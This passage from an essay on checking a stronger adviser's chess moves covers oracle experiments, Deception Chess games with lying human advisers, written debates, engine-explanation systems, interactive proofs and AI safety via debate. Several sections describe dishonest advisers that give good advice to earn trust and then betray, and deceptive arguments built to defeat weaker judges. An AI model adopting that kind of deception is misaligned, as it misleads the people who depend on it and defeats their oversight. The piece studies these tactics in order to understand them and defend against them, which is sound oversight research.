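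The verifier must also be able to follow the proof. A child who can't add in binary can't use the rule for Nim, and a proof that relies on advanced mathematics may be short but useless to most people. The verifier can leave finding the proof to the stronger player.

This makes the second premise less informative than it appears. If an "irregular" game means one without a short proof, the premise is true by definition. If it means a game that looks complicated or has no known pattern, the premise may be false, since Connect Four looked irregular until Allis found his rules. In Yudkowsky's definition of a rich domain, the search space is too irregular for *us* to find all the best strategies. This depends on what we can do at present, so a domain could stop being rich when someone proves a theorem.

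Nobody knows of any such regularity for the opening position of chess, despite centuries of study and decades of work with computers. The solved games also suggest that a proof by search would be very long. Connect Four has about 10^12.7 positions, and the proof for the starting position needed about 10^8. The figures are 10^20.7 and 10^14.1 for checkers, and 10^28 and 10^18.2 for Othello. In each game, the exponent for the proof is between 63 and 68 per cent of the exponent for the number of positions.

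If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would need between 10^28 and 10^31 positions. The machine imagined earlier, as fast as a million Deep Blues, would take from a few million to several hundred million years to examine them. This range is a rough guess from three games, and the researchers didn't all count positions in the same way. Even its low end is much more than the 2.2 × 10^22 positions that the square root of Tromp's count would suggest.

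However, nobody has ruled out a shorter proof. Connect Four shows that a change of method can make a particular board easier to solve than expected. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann had proved that, under a natural encoding, the binary decision diagrams for all Connect Four positions grow exponentially with board size. With 64 gigabytes of memory, they could solve the game only on a 6-by-6 board. A later hybrid method would have needed an estimated 93 days and 192 gigabytes for the standard board. Böck used a more compact encoding, with one yes-or-no variable per square instead of two, plus an extra row, and solved the standard board in 47 hours with less memory.

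Solving chess would require a far larger improvement than that. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology, and *Othello is Solved* suggests that theoretical breakthroughs might be necessary.

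## Choosing between moves on a stronger player's advice

In most middlegame positions, nobody has a proof a club player could read. A verifier who must still choose a move can ask the engine, or another strong player, why the recommended move is good. The third premise is that no other kind of check gives as much assurance as an exhaustive one, and an explanation is the most obvious alternative to test. If the adviser is honest, the verifier can gain from advice he only half understands, but he may not know whether the adviser wants him to win.

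### Advisers that may want the player to lose

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed a way to study this problem. An *oracle* is an AI system that can affect the world only by sending messages. In their design, a player starts a game with a randomly chosen oracle that plays far better than he or his opponent does. An honest oracle tries to help him win, and a dishonest one tries to make him lose. He knows the probability of getting each kind but not which he has, and a dishonest oracle is likely enough that he would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it.

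The paper suggests training the oracles the way AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, was trained. This would take four programs: the advised player, an honest oracle, a dishonest oracle, and an opponent with no information about the oracles. To test whether the advice has any effect, the player would choose a move before receiving the oracle's advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed.

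How much trust the player needs depends on how much he can lose. Say the oracle is honest with probability p. Honest advice raises his expected score by g, and dishonest advice lowers it by l. Following the advice without judging it pays if

p × g > (1 − p) × l.

Suppose the probability p that the advice is good is 0.2. In an even position, the player expects to score 0.5 and could lose all of it by following bad advice. For the risk to be worthwhile, the gain g from good advice would have to be more than 2, which is impossible because a win is worth only 1. In a nearly lost position, where he expects 0.05, g only has to be more than 0.2. Miller and colleagues therefore want to identify hopeless positions and discount them, since a player who follows advice there has not shown that he can judge it.

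A dishonest oracle has a difficult task because the player stops listening if its moves are obviously bad, so it needs moves that look good and fail several moves later. It can also recommend strong moves to gain his trust, but these may give him a position he can win without help. An honest oracle may struggle to convince the player when the best move looks strange, as many tablebase moves do, because a dishonest oracle could defend a bad move with the same words. The honest oracle may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that the player can recognise as good.

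### Two games with lying advisers

In 2023, after a suggestion by Yudkowsky, members of an online forum tried a version of this with people as the advisers. A weak player faced a chess program and received advice from three stronger players, one honest and two dishonest. The advisers could argue for their moves and against each other's in a text chat. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) describes the first of the two games, in which he was the honest adviser.

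| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Advised player | roughly 800 to 900 (US Chess Federation scale) | a beginner |
| Advisers | roughly 1,500 to 1,600 (same scale) | about 1,900 (Chess.com scale) |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, listed at 1,600 but probably nearer 1,200 to 1,300 | Komodo 10, listed at 1,400 but probably weaker |
| Time limit | 3 hours, of which they used about 2½ | 3 hours, of which they used a little over 2 |
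| Result | the advised player won | the advised player lost |

Alex, the advised player, had White in the first game. His first serious mistake was pushing a pawn to d6 on move 17. A dishonest adviser, Adam Yedidia, suggested the move, and the honest adviser did not object because he overlooked Black's best reply.

On move 21, Alex was deciding whether to move the queen to d5 or d3. Zane recommended d5. The other dishonest adviser, aphyer, privately agreed that d5 was best, so he argued against it, claiming that the queen might get trapped there and that the suggestion was probably a plot. Alex played d3. When the participants later analysed the game with an engine, they found that d3 was the best move and that the queen really could have been trapped on d5, so aphyer had accidentally saved Alex from a mistake.

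On move 30, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning ending. The idea made everyone suspicious, and Alex chose another move, which also won. Miller and colleagues had predicted that an honest adviser would face this difficulty.

Alex won the game but misjudged his advisers. At the end, he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that aphyer was the honest one. He had concentrated on judging the moves, avoided any that looked risky, and treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence. He felt that he was playing better than he would have alone. He also found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to think of good ones himself, though it is disputed whether checking is generally easier than producing. But aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him. aphyer thought this would quite likely have worked if Komodo had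 held out for another 15 moves, but it gave away pawns and lost quickly.

A single move decided the second game, in which Max, the beginner, played Black. On move 22, his knight could capture a rook on a1. One of the dishonest advisers recommended the capture, and the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. The group was running short of time, and Max took the rook at once. White then captured his queen with its own queen and checkmated him on move 34. Max could have seen the danger by looking one ply past his own move.

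Max was better than Alex at spotting the liars, but he still played the losing move. After the game, he said he was sure the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once he knew, he identified the second with 90 per cent confidence.

The advisers in the second game could hardly discuss lines of more than one or two moves, because Max could not follow longer ones. They argued about general strategy instead, and the honest adviser found it harder to show that his suggestions were better. Almost any move can be defended with a general principle, so a player who cannot follow the lines has little basis for choosing between moves.

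Two games show very little. One win and one loss are compatible with nearly any view of how well people can use untrustworthy advice, and the games differed in too many ways to blame the second result on the wider gap in skill:

- The players, the advisers and the opponent were all different.
- The opponents' true strength was uncertain, and the first one played badly.
- Max was unsure of chess notation and at least once played a move he had not intended.
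- He did not know how many of his advisers were lying.
- Time pressure affected the decisive move in the second game.
- The honest adviser in the first game made mistakes of his own, and the dishonest ones were amateurs at deception.
- Neither player played comparison games without advice or with only honest advisers.

Readers disagreed about whether all of these conditions spoil the test. One argued that people who oversee AI systems will also be confused and short of time, and that an honest adviser should be able to prevent such errors. That is a good reason to include these conditions in an experiment, but the experiment would need to vary them separately to show which mattered.

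In a larger experiment, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*) put one dishonest member in a team of four language models and found that this member could turn a typical advantage into a losing position.

### Written debates about a single move

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried a version of the test that needed fewer resources. He showed readers a chess position and wrote arguments for two moves, as if two AI systems, one truthful and one deceptive, were debating.

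In the first debate, readers could only study fixed arguments. Three readers who posted their choices, with ratings from about 1,450 to 2,100 on different scales, all picked the weaker move. The lowest rated had at first agreed with the truthful side, but he couldn't follow that side's long main line and took its length as a sign of deception. He concluded that once a line went three or more moves deep, he couldn't rule out hidden traps and had to go with whichever side was more persuasive. The two moves were close in strength, so the wrong choice would have done little harm.

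In the second debate, readers could ask questions. White could push the pawn in front of the king's rook one square, to h3, or two, to h4. The same reader questioned both sides at length. He tried out several lines and at one point pretended he would ignore both sides and play one of two moves of his own. He chose h4 and was about 75 per cent confident that its advocate was truthful.

An engine rated h3 two pawns better for White and h4 two pawns better for Black. Either of the moves he had pretended to consider would have kept the position level, so he would have done better to ignore the advice.

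The advocate of h4 deceived the reader about one reply, claiming that Black could not capture a pawn on g4 because White would win material. White does win material in that line, but Black gets a winning position. The reader accepted the claim and asked about other replies. Later, even with the engine's analysis, he could not see why Black was winning after twelve plies, and he wrote that he would never have found it in a real game.

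The line ended before the game was over, so the reader could check each move in it but not the judgement at the end. Willis thought asking the truthful side about the capture would have exposed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. The sides answered only the reader's questions, not each other, so a false claim could go unchallenged unless the reader asked about it.

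These debates are weaker evidence than the two games. Only a few readers took part, and Willis, who wrote both sides, was a weaker player than one of them. He also admitted that his positions were too complicated and his explanations were not persuasive enough. But in one debate, a careful questioner became much more confident without finding the one reply that mattered.

### When the adviser can be trusted

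Several larger studies leave out dishonesty. They show how much a weaker player can gain from a stronger one who is trying to help.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired two chess programs. Maia predicts the moves that human players of a given strength would make, while Leela is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Whenever the programs disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The table below gives the team's average score per game over 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a draw counted as half a point. In this test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

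| Who chose the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Stockfish as manager, weakest setting | 0.478 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result | 0.501 |
| A network trained on the results of games | 0.544 |
| A program that played out both moves to the end | 0.799 |

Choosing well between the two moves helped, but making Stockfish a much stronger manager added little. At its greatest search depth, Stockfish would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it chose moves it could have followed up itself, although Maia and Leela had to play the rest of the game. The trained network did better even though it never saw the two proposed moves. It had learned which program to choose in each kind of position. The last manager could not be used in a real game because it required knowing exactly how the opponent would reply.

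The gains shrank when Leela was stronger than Maia. In the two most unequal teams, neither Stockfish nor the trained network improved on Leela playing alone. The managers could rely on both members of the team trying to win. These results suggest that a person with a far stronger and equally trustworthy adviser would find it hard to do better than always following its moves.

A little help from a trusted stronger player can decide a game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500. A full-strength helper, rated 3190, could replace a few of White's moves. Without help, White averaged 0.515 points per game. One well-timed move raised this to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. When the help came at random moments, one move made no difference and five raised the average only to 0.585.

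Most of the benefit came from knowing when to intervene. White played the helper's moves without checking them. Keren did not test harmful advice, but the result suggests that a dishonest adviser could also do most of its damage with one or two moves. It could give good advice for the rest of the game, as aphyer had planned to do. Both players were weakened engines, whose errors are partly random, so the figures may not carry over to people.

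An honest adviser also has to think about what the weaker player will do next. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built engines for two kinds of team chess. In one, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In the other, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses the move. The weak partner was always a version of Maia trained on the games of players rated 1100.

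All three new engines beat Leela in both kinds of team chess, scoring up to about 66 per cent in the first and 60 per cent in the second. In ordinary chess against Leela, none of them scored more than 14 per cent, and the engine that did best in the second kind of team chess scored 0.5 per cent. Leela often found a stronger move but left its partner in a position the partner could not handle. The new engines also led the other team's weak partner into more mistakes, so information about a weaker player can be used to help or mislead him.

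The partners in this experiment were on the same side, and the weaker one had no way to reject a move. Players who can follow up a move easily can't necessarily check it. For example, a player might continue well after a sound sacrifice without being able to tell whether it was sound.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the weaker player's own judgement. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that separated the lines it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that another program could learn from and that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They then showed positions illustrating these patterns, with AlphaZero's moves, to four leading grandmasters.

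In one example, most players would continue an attack on the black king by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. After studying such examples, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. Learning from the moves is better than following advice blindly, because the players could apply what they had learned without consulting the program.

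Four players are a small sample, and the test measured whether they agreed with AlphaZero, which the researchers trusted to be right. The test doesn't show that a grandmaster could detect a bad pattern taught in the same way. A club player might not learn from the examples at all.

### Explaining moves in words

Two systems from October 2026 explain chess moves in ordinary language. An explanation can read well and still be false, so the main question is how the systems' designers test whether explanations are true.

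Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to one of Leela's networks. The result, called QUEEN, recommends a move, predicts the line that will follow, and explains both in prose. Its estimated rating after 32 games was 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730. The researchers tested the three parts of an explanation separately:

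- They judged the recommended move by playing strength and by comparison with Stockfish.
- They used Stockfish to check every move of the predicted line. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected win rate by 10 per cent or more.
- They had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate the prose from 1 to 5.

In a sample of 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's first move was not a mistake 97.1 per cent of the time, but only 66.6 per cent of its predicted lines were free of mistakes. So in roughly three positions out of ten, it recommended an acceptable move but supported it with a faulty line. A verifier who checked the line might reject a good move, or miss the fault and accept the move for a bad reason.

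QUEEN's written explanations were even less reliable. They scored 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for their use of chess concepts, on which GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player, scored 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues say that QUEEN can describe patterns that are not on the board and that its training may have spread such errors. The ratings are only rough evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded both its own explanations and those of QUEEN, which had first learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's examples. No one tested whether the explanations helped people judge moves.

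*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses a stricter test. The test starts with a good move and a weaker alternative, and Stockfish plays several plausible continuations after each. A language model sees some of the resulting positions and has to state a feature that is present after the good move and absent after the weaker one. It writes the feature as a short program that returns yes or no for any position.

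The researchers then run the program on 24 positions the model has not seen. Eight come after the good move and eight after the weaker one. The other eight also come after the good move, but the player has since made a mistake and lost the advantage. These look much like the first group, so they expose features that have little to do with the advantage. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups but still be true after the advantage is gone. The score is the program's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

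When the researchers asked eight language models directly for such features, the average scores were between 3 and 17 per cent. Their method, BinProp, has a model collect features that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then picks those that fit the move. BinProp raised the scores to between 17 and 30 per cent.

Even the best of these scores is low. A program that answered at random for each position would average about 35 per cent by this measure. Real features can do worse because positions within a group are similar, so a feature that is wrong about one is often wrong about most of them. Some individual features scored much higher, at 87.5 per cent.

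Fifteen titled players also compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct questioning. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 answers, but the margin of error includes an even split. When two players saw the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. If strong players often disagree about which explanation is better, a weaker player can hardly rely on their own impression.

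Press and Golubev do not claim that their explanations reproduce the engine's reasoning. The test also depends on Stockfish to play the continuations and evaluate which side is better. The test can show that a feature tends to go with an advantage, provided Stockfish is right. A verifier who didn't trust the engine would need another source for the continuations and the evaluations.

### How checking can strengthen a wrong belief

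A verifier who investigates an adviser's answer may become more confident in it even when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this outside chess in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), with 106 freelance workers. Each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read a language model's answer (from an early version of GPT-4), and revised their estimates. They then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model.

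The model had no instructions to deceive anyone, and the participants knew that it was usually right. It answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. After their research, the participants chose the right answer 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting all the model's answers without reading them.

Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose when they read it and again after the research. It also rose when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. The list of points did not help them much, because experts judged only 39 per cent of the points for the model's wrong answers likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

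A chess verifier who tries a few replies and finds no refutation could make the same mistake. Suppose he thinks a six-ply claim has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and that if it is unsound, only one of its 42,875 lines refutes it. If he tries 100 lines at random and finds no refutation, his estimate should rise only to 50.06 per cent. He can learn more if he knows which lines to check, but for that he needs good judgement or someone he trusts to point him to the right one.

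Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment, in which people talking with a language model had done better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants were more often right when the conversation was short, and most often when they asked nothing. This suggests that many of them gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A chess player can do the same by playing his own move when he sees that it wins and the engine's move when he doesn't. He will play better than he would alone, but he depends entirely on the engine's honesty for every move he can't judge.

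The experiment used an old model, simple forms of help and questions with only two answers. The researchers say it reveals little about more elaborate methods, such as a debate in which a second strong model looks for the flaw.

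## Interactive proofs and debate

A club player who cannot follow his adviser's lines can still check the advice through a method of questioning that works even if the player plays badly and the adviser wants to deceive him. This method is the strongest counterexample to the third premise, that no other kind of check gives as much assurance as an exhaustive one.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson tells a story called *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, which he learned from Steven Rudich. A man on a street corner claims to be God. To prove it he beats Kasparov at chess, but the crowd replies that this only makes him good at chess. He then claims that nobody can possibly beat him when he plays White, and invites them to try every sequence of moves. Someone objects that there are more sequences than atoms in the universe, so they would die long before they finished.

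Aaronson explains that the objector is wrong because the crowd can ask a short series of random questions, each following on from the last answer. If the man can win every time, they can become as sure of it as they like, and if he can't, they will expose him. Complexity theorists conjecture that he would need longer than the age of the universe to prove that he can win by lecturing to a silent audience.

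### The theorem behind the story

In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has little time but can choose his questions at random. Aaronson (2008), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, gives two requirements:

- If the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept it with a probability above 2/3.
- If the claim is false, no prover can make him accept it with a probability above 1/3.

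The verifier can make the chance of error as small as he likes by repeating the questioning and taking the majority verdict. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs when the verifier's time is polynomial. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course at Boston University, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found interactive proofs for a large class of counting problems on 13 December 1989. Thirteen days later, Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

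The theorem covers chess on an n-by-n board only if the number of moves in a game is at most polynomial in n, as it is under the fifty-move rule. *Heh*, a blog post about an alien who claims to play perfect chess, points out that without such a limit, a single prover may be unable to convince anyone.

Short written proofs probably don't exist for every win in these games. In an interactive proof, the verifier chooses each question after receiving the previous answer, so the prover cannot prepare for it.

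### Checking a sum without adding it up

The theorem rests on the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund and his colleagues devised. A small polynomial is enough to show how it works:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

If each variable is 0 or 1, there are eight combinations. The values of g are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 12. The verifier knows the formula for g and wants to confirm the total, but is willing to evaluate g only once. Both sides work with remainders after division by the prime number 101, so there are only 101 possible numbers. The numbers below are all too small to be affected by this.

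1. The prover leaves x₁ as an unknown, X, and adds up g over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃. This gives 8X³ + 2X + 1, which he sends to the verifier. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11. They add up to 12, as they should.
2. The verifier still doesn't know whether this is the right polynomial. He picks a random number, say 2, and works out that the polynomial equals 69 there. The prover now has to show that g(2, x₂, x₃), added up over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, comes to 69.
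3. The prover leaves x₂ as the unknown and sends 34 + X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69. The verifier picks 5, where the polynomial equals 39.
4. The prover leaves x₃ as the unknown and sends 16 + 7X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 23, which add up to 39. The verifier picks 4, where the polynomial equals 44.
5. The verifier works out g(2, 5, 4) = 16 + 8 + 20 = 44. The numbers match, and he accepts.

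Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 13. If he sent the true first polynomial, the verifier would immediately see that the claim was false, because the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. He has to send a false polynomial instead, and then another in each later round to stay consistent with the one before. The table shows one way he might try this, with the same random numbers.

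| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial he sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Value there | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 2 | 71 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + X | 35 + X | 35 + 36 = 71 | 5 | 40 | 39 |
| 3 | 16 + 7X | 16 + 8X | 16 + 24 = 40 | 4 | 48 | 44 |

Each polynomial passes the test at 0 and 1. The last one commits the prover to g(2, 5, 4) = 48, but the verifier's single calculation gives 44.

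The prover's lie goes undetected only if a false polynomial equals the true one at the number the verifier picks. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, and two different straight lines at no more than one. The prover's chance of success over the three rounds is therefore at most (3 + 1 + 1)/101, or about 5 per cent. With a prime near 10^18 in place of 101, it would be less than one in 10^17.

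The prover must send each polynomial before he learns the random number. If he had known the verifier would pick 2, he could have sent 8X³ − X² + 4X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, and at 2 it equals 69, the true value. He could then have answered honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would have accepted the false total.

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 variables, the sum has about 1.3 × 10^30 terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. The sum-check protocol is also far more reliable than sampling lines of play, which can easily miss the one that fails. A false total forces the prover to send a polynomial that is wrong at nearly every point, so a random test almost always exposes it.

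### From sums to games

To apply this method to a game, we write each move as a string of 0s and 1s and build a polynomial that equals 1 if a line of play ends in a win for White and 0 otherwise. *Lecture Notes 22* shows how to translate logic into arithmetic, with "x and y" becoming xy and "not x" becoming 1 − x. We add the values of White's options because he needs only one good move, and multiply the values of Black's options because every reply by Black has to lose. White can force a win if the final result is not zero.

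Suppose White picks 0 or 1, then Black picks 0 or 1, and White wins unless White picked 0 and Black picked 1. Counting a White win as 1 and a loss as 0, we multiply over Black's replies and add over White's moves. This gives (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so White can force a win. If Black could also win by answering 1 with 1, the result would be (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0, and White could not force a win.

In his lecture, Aaronson describes this as turning chess into a different game, played with polynomials, in which the verifier's best strategy is to move at random. The verifier therefore doesn't need to be good at chess.

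Each multiplication can double the degree of the polynomial. After forty doublings the degree could be over a trillion, and the prover could not write the polynomial out. To keep the degree low, the protocol replaces x², x³ and all higher powers of a variable with x. This doesn't change the result of the game, because 0 and 1 stay the same when multiplied by themselves. The prover has to justify each replacement in an extra round.

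The questioning therefore takes longer than the fable suggests. Suppose a game can last up to forty moves by each side, and each move takes 14 binary digits: six for the starting square, six for the destination, and two for the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. The protocol in the lecture notes would take about 630,000 rounds. A full version would need more, because it would also have to track the position and check that moves are legal. A computer could still do the verifier's part, whereas a proof tree for chess might have 10^60 lines.

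To check a move, the verifier would run the protocol on the resulting position. He would then know that the position is won, but not how to win it or whether the prover plays well in other positions. A reader of Aaronson's story points out that there might be a clever way to win from the opening that takes no godlike calculation once found. *Heh* suggests a stronger test, based on work by Feigenbaum and Fortnow. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, anyone who can solve most cases drawn from a certain random distribution can solve every case with some extra calculation. The verifier could draw positions from that distribution and ask for an interactive proof of each result.

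### Why an engine cannot give such a proof

In the example, the prover had to add up all the values of g before he could send his first polynomial. With v variables, he has to evaluate g roughly 2^v times. For chess, he would have to consider all of the roughly 10^120 lines of play.

An engine's estimates are useless here because the verifier rejects a polynomial if even one coefficient is slightly wrong. Even an engine that always found the best move would not have the coefficients. The random numbers also produce "moves" that aren't chess moves, such as one whose digits are 2, 5 and 4, and skill at chess doesn't help to evaluate them.

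The third premise is therefore false as a general statement about games of limited length, because a verifier can become almost certain of a result without examining every reply. But the prover must do at least as much work as an exhaustive check would take, so this kind of proof is as infeasible for the opening position as a complete tablebase.

Interactive proofs are more practical for calculations that someone can actually carry out. In a *doubly-efficient* interactive proof, the prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier much less. Computer scientists developed these proofs so that people could give a long calculation to an untrusted machine and check the answer with much less computation. The owner of an engine could in principle use one to prove that the program had searched ten million positions exactly as its code requires and arrived at a score of +30 centipawns. The verifier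 would then know that nobody had tampered with the search, but not whether the position was really better for White.

### Two players dispute one line

Outside games, the sum-check protocol is also limited by the verifier's need for an exact formula, because he has to evaluate a polynomial at points such as (2, 5, 4). Whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, and a person who can say whether a clause is clear cannot say what the verdict would be if its clarity were 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that consult a black box such as human judgement.

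A second prover can get around the problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches or the weather, because each has to answer the other's strongest point.

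In chess, the debate is a game. One engine claims that a move wins, a second engine disputes this, and they play from the resulting position to the end of the game, so the verifier only has to know the rules. In the human trials with chess advisers, the lines of play usually stopped while the result was still open to argument.

If both engines play perfectly, the result of one game shows whether the claim is true, even though the verifier sees only one path through the tree. If the move wins, the first engine has a good answer to everything the second can try, and it will deliver checkmate. Otherwise, the second engine has a reply that prevents the win, and another after each of the first engine's later moves.

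Debates can also settle questions that don't look like games. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Say Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks she is wrong:

```
Alice: 4 primes from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15     Bob disputes 8 to 15
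Alice: 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15          Bob disputes 12 to 15
Alice: 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15         Bob disputes 14 to 15
Alice: 14 is not prime, 15 is prime             Bob disputes 15
```

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate would take 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with optimal play and polynomially many turns, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who only reads a proposed solution can settle questions in NP. The theorem doesn't limit the debaters' computing power. To dispute the right half of the range, Bob has to know how many primes it contains, and the best known methods for counting them take exponential time for large numbers.

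Whether debate works with real AI systems depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and describe it as an empirical question. A game between two imperfect engines shows only that one failed to beat the other. If they are copies of the same program, they may overlook the same moves. Suppose the first engine claims a draw in a seven-piece ending that its opponent can win, but only with hundreds of accurate moves. Without a tablebase, the second engine will probably not find the win, and the judge will accept a false claim even though the game was fair.

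### When neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano ran into a more general form of this problem in 2020. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes how they had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions, many from the book *Thinking Physics*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debaters on the wrong side could build long, complicated chains of argument to which their opponents had no short, simple rebuttal. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*.

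Suppose that N is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, and Alice claims that N is prime. She splits her claim into two statements, that N has no factor in the lower half of the range of possible factors and that it has none in the upper half. Bob can run a fast test which shows that N is not prime, so he knows that one of the statements is false, but he doesn't know which, because nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number. If the rules let him challenge only one statement, he has to guess, and he has to guess again each time Alice splits the range. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is one in 1,024, and narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand rounds.

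Alice does not have to know where the flaw is either. She can produce the argument easily, while Bob would have to solve an intractable problem to refute it. In this example he could show the judge the fast test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut.

The judge could reject any long argument that nobody can verify in full, but he would then reject honest arguments too, since a sound argument with a thousand steps looks much the same as one with a hidden flaw. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, in the worst case judges can decide only when one side has given positive proof, which makes debate less powerful.

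### Making the whole argument available

Brown-Cohen and colleagues dealt with the problem in 2023 by requiring the debaters to write out every step. In their model, *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does much less work than either debater.

In their simplest method, the first debater writes down the entire calculation, the second points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest side can always find a real mistake because it can go through the calculation from the beginning. The table shows how the work grows for a calculation that takes T steps and uses S memory. The length of each question to a human judge is l, and K is a measure of sensitivity explained below.

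| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
| Judge can question separate copies of each debater | T log T | l log T | a fixed number |
| As above, but human answers vary at random | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The number K limits how much the final answer can change when people's judgements change slightly. If K is 1, a change of one percentage point in the probability that people approve any step can change the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The first debater leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If the second debater objects, the judge asks a group of raters that one question and checks whether close to three-quarters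 of them agree.

The number of answers needed does not grow with T, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, assuming the logarithm in its formula is natural. Constants in proofs of this kind are often far larger than necessary, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. The theorem shows that human effort need not grow with the length of the calculation, but it does not show that the effort would be practical.

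It also rests on two strong assumptions. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements very accurately, and people must be able to check the full argument in polynomial time if they read all of it. A chess claim over six plies meets the second condition because the engine can write out the whole proof tree for a second engine to search, but a claim about the opening position does not, because nobody can produce the tree.

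### Asking for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate* avoids writing everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two sides different tasks:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
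4. They repeat the process with that claim until a person can settle what remains.

In the factoring example, suppose Alice splits the range into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, so he gives each a probability of 0.9. To win, Alice has to find a claim for which 0.9 is clearly wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw in her argument. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can do no better than guess.

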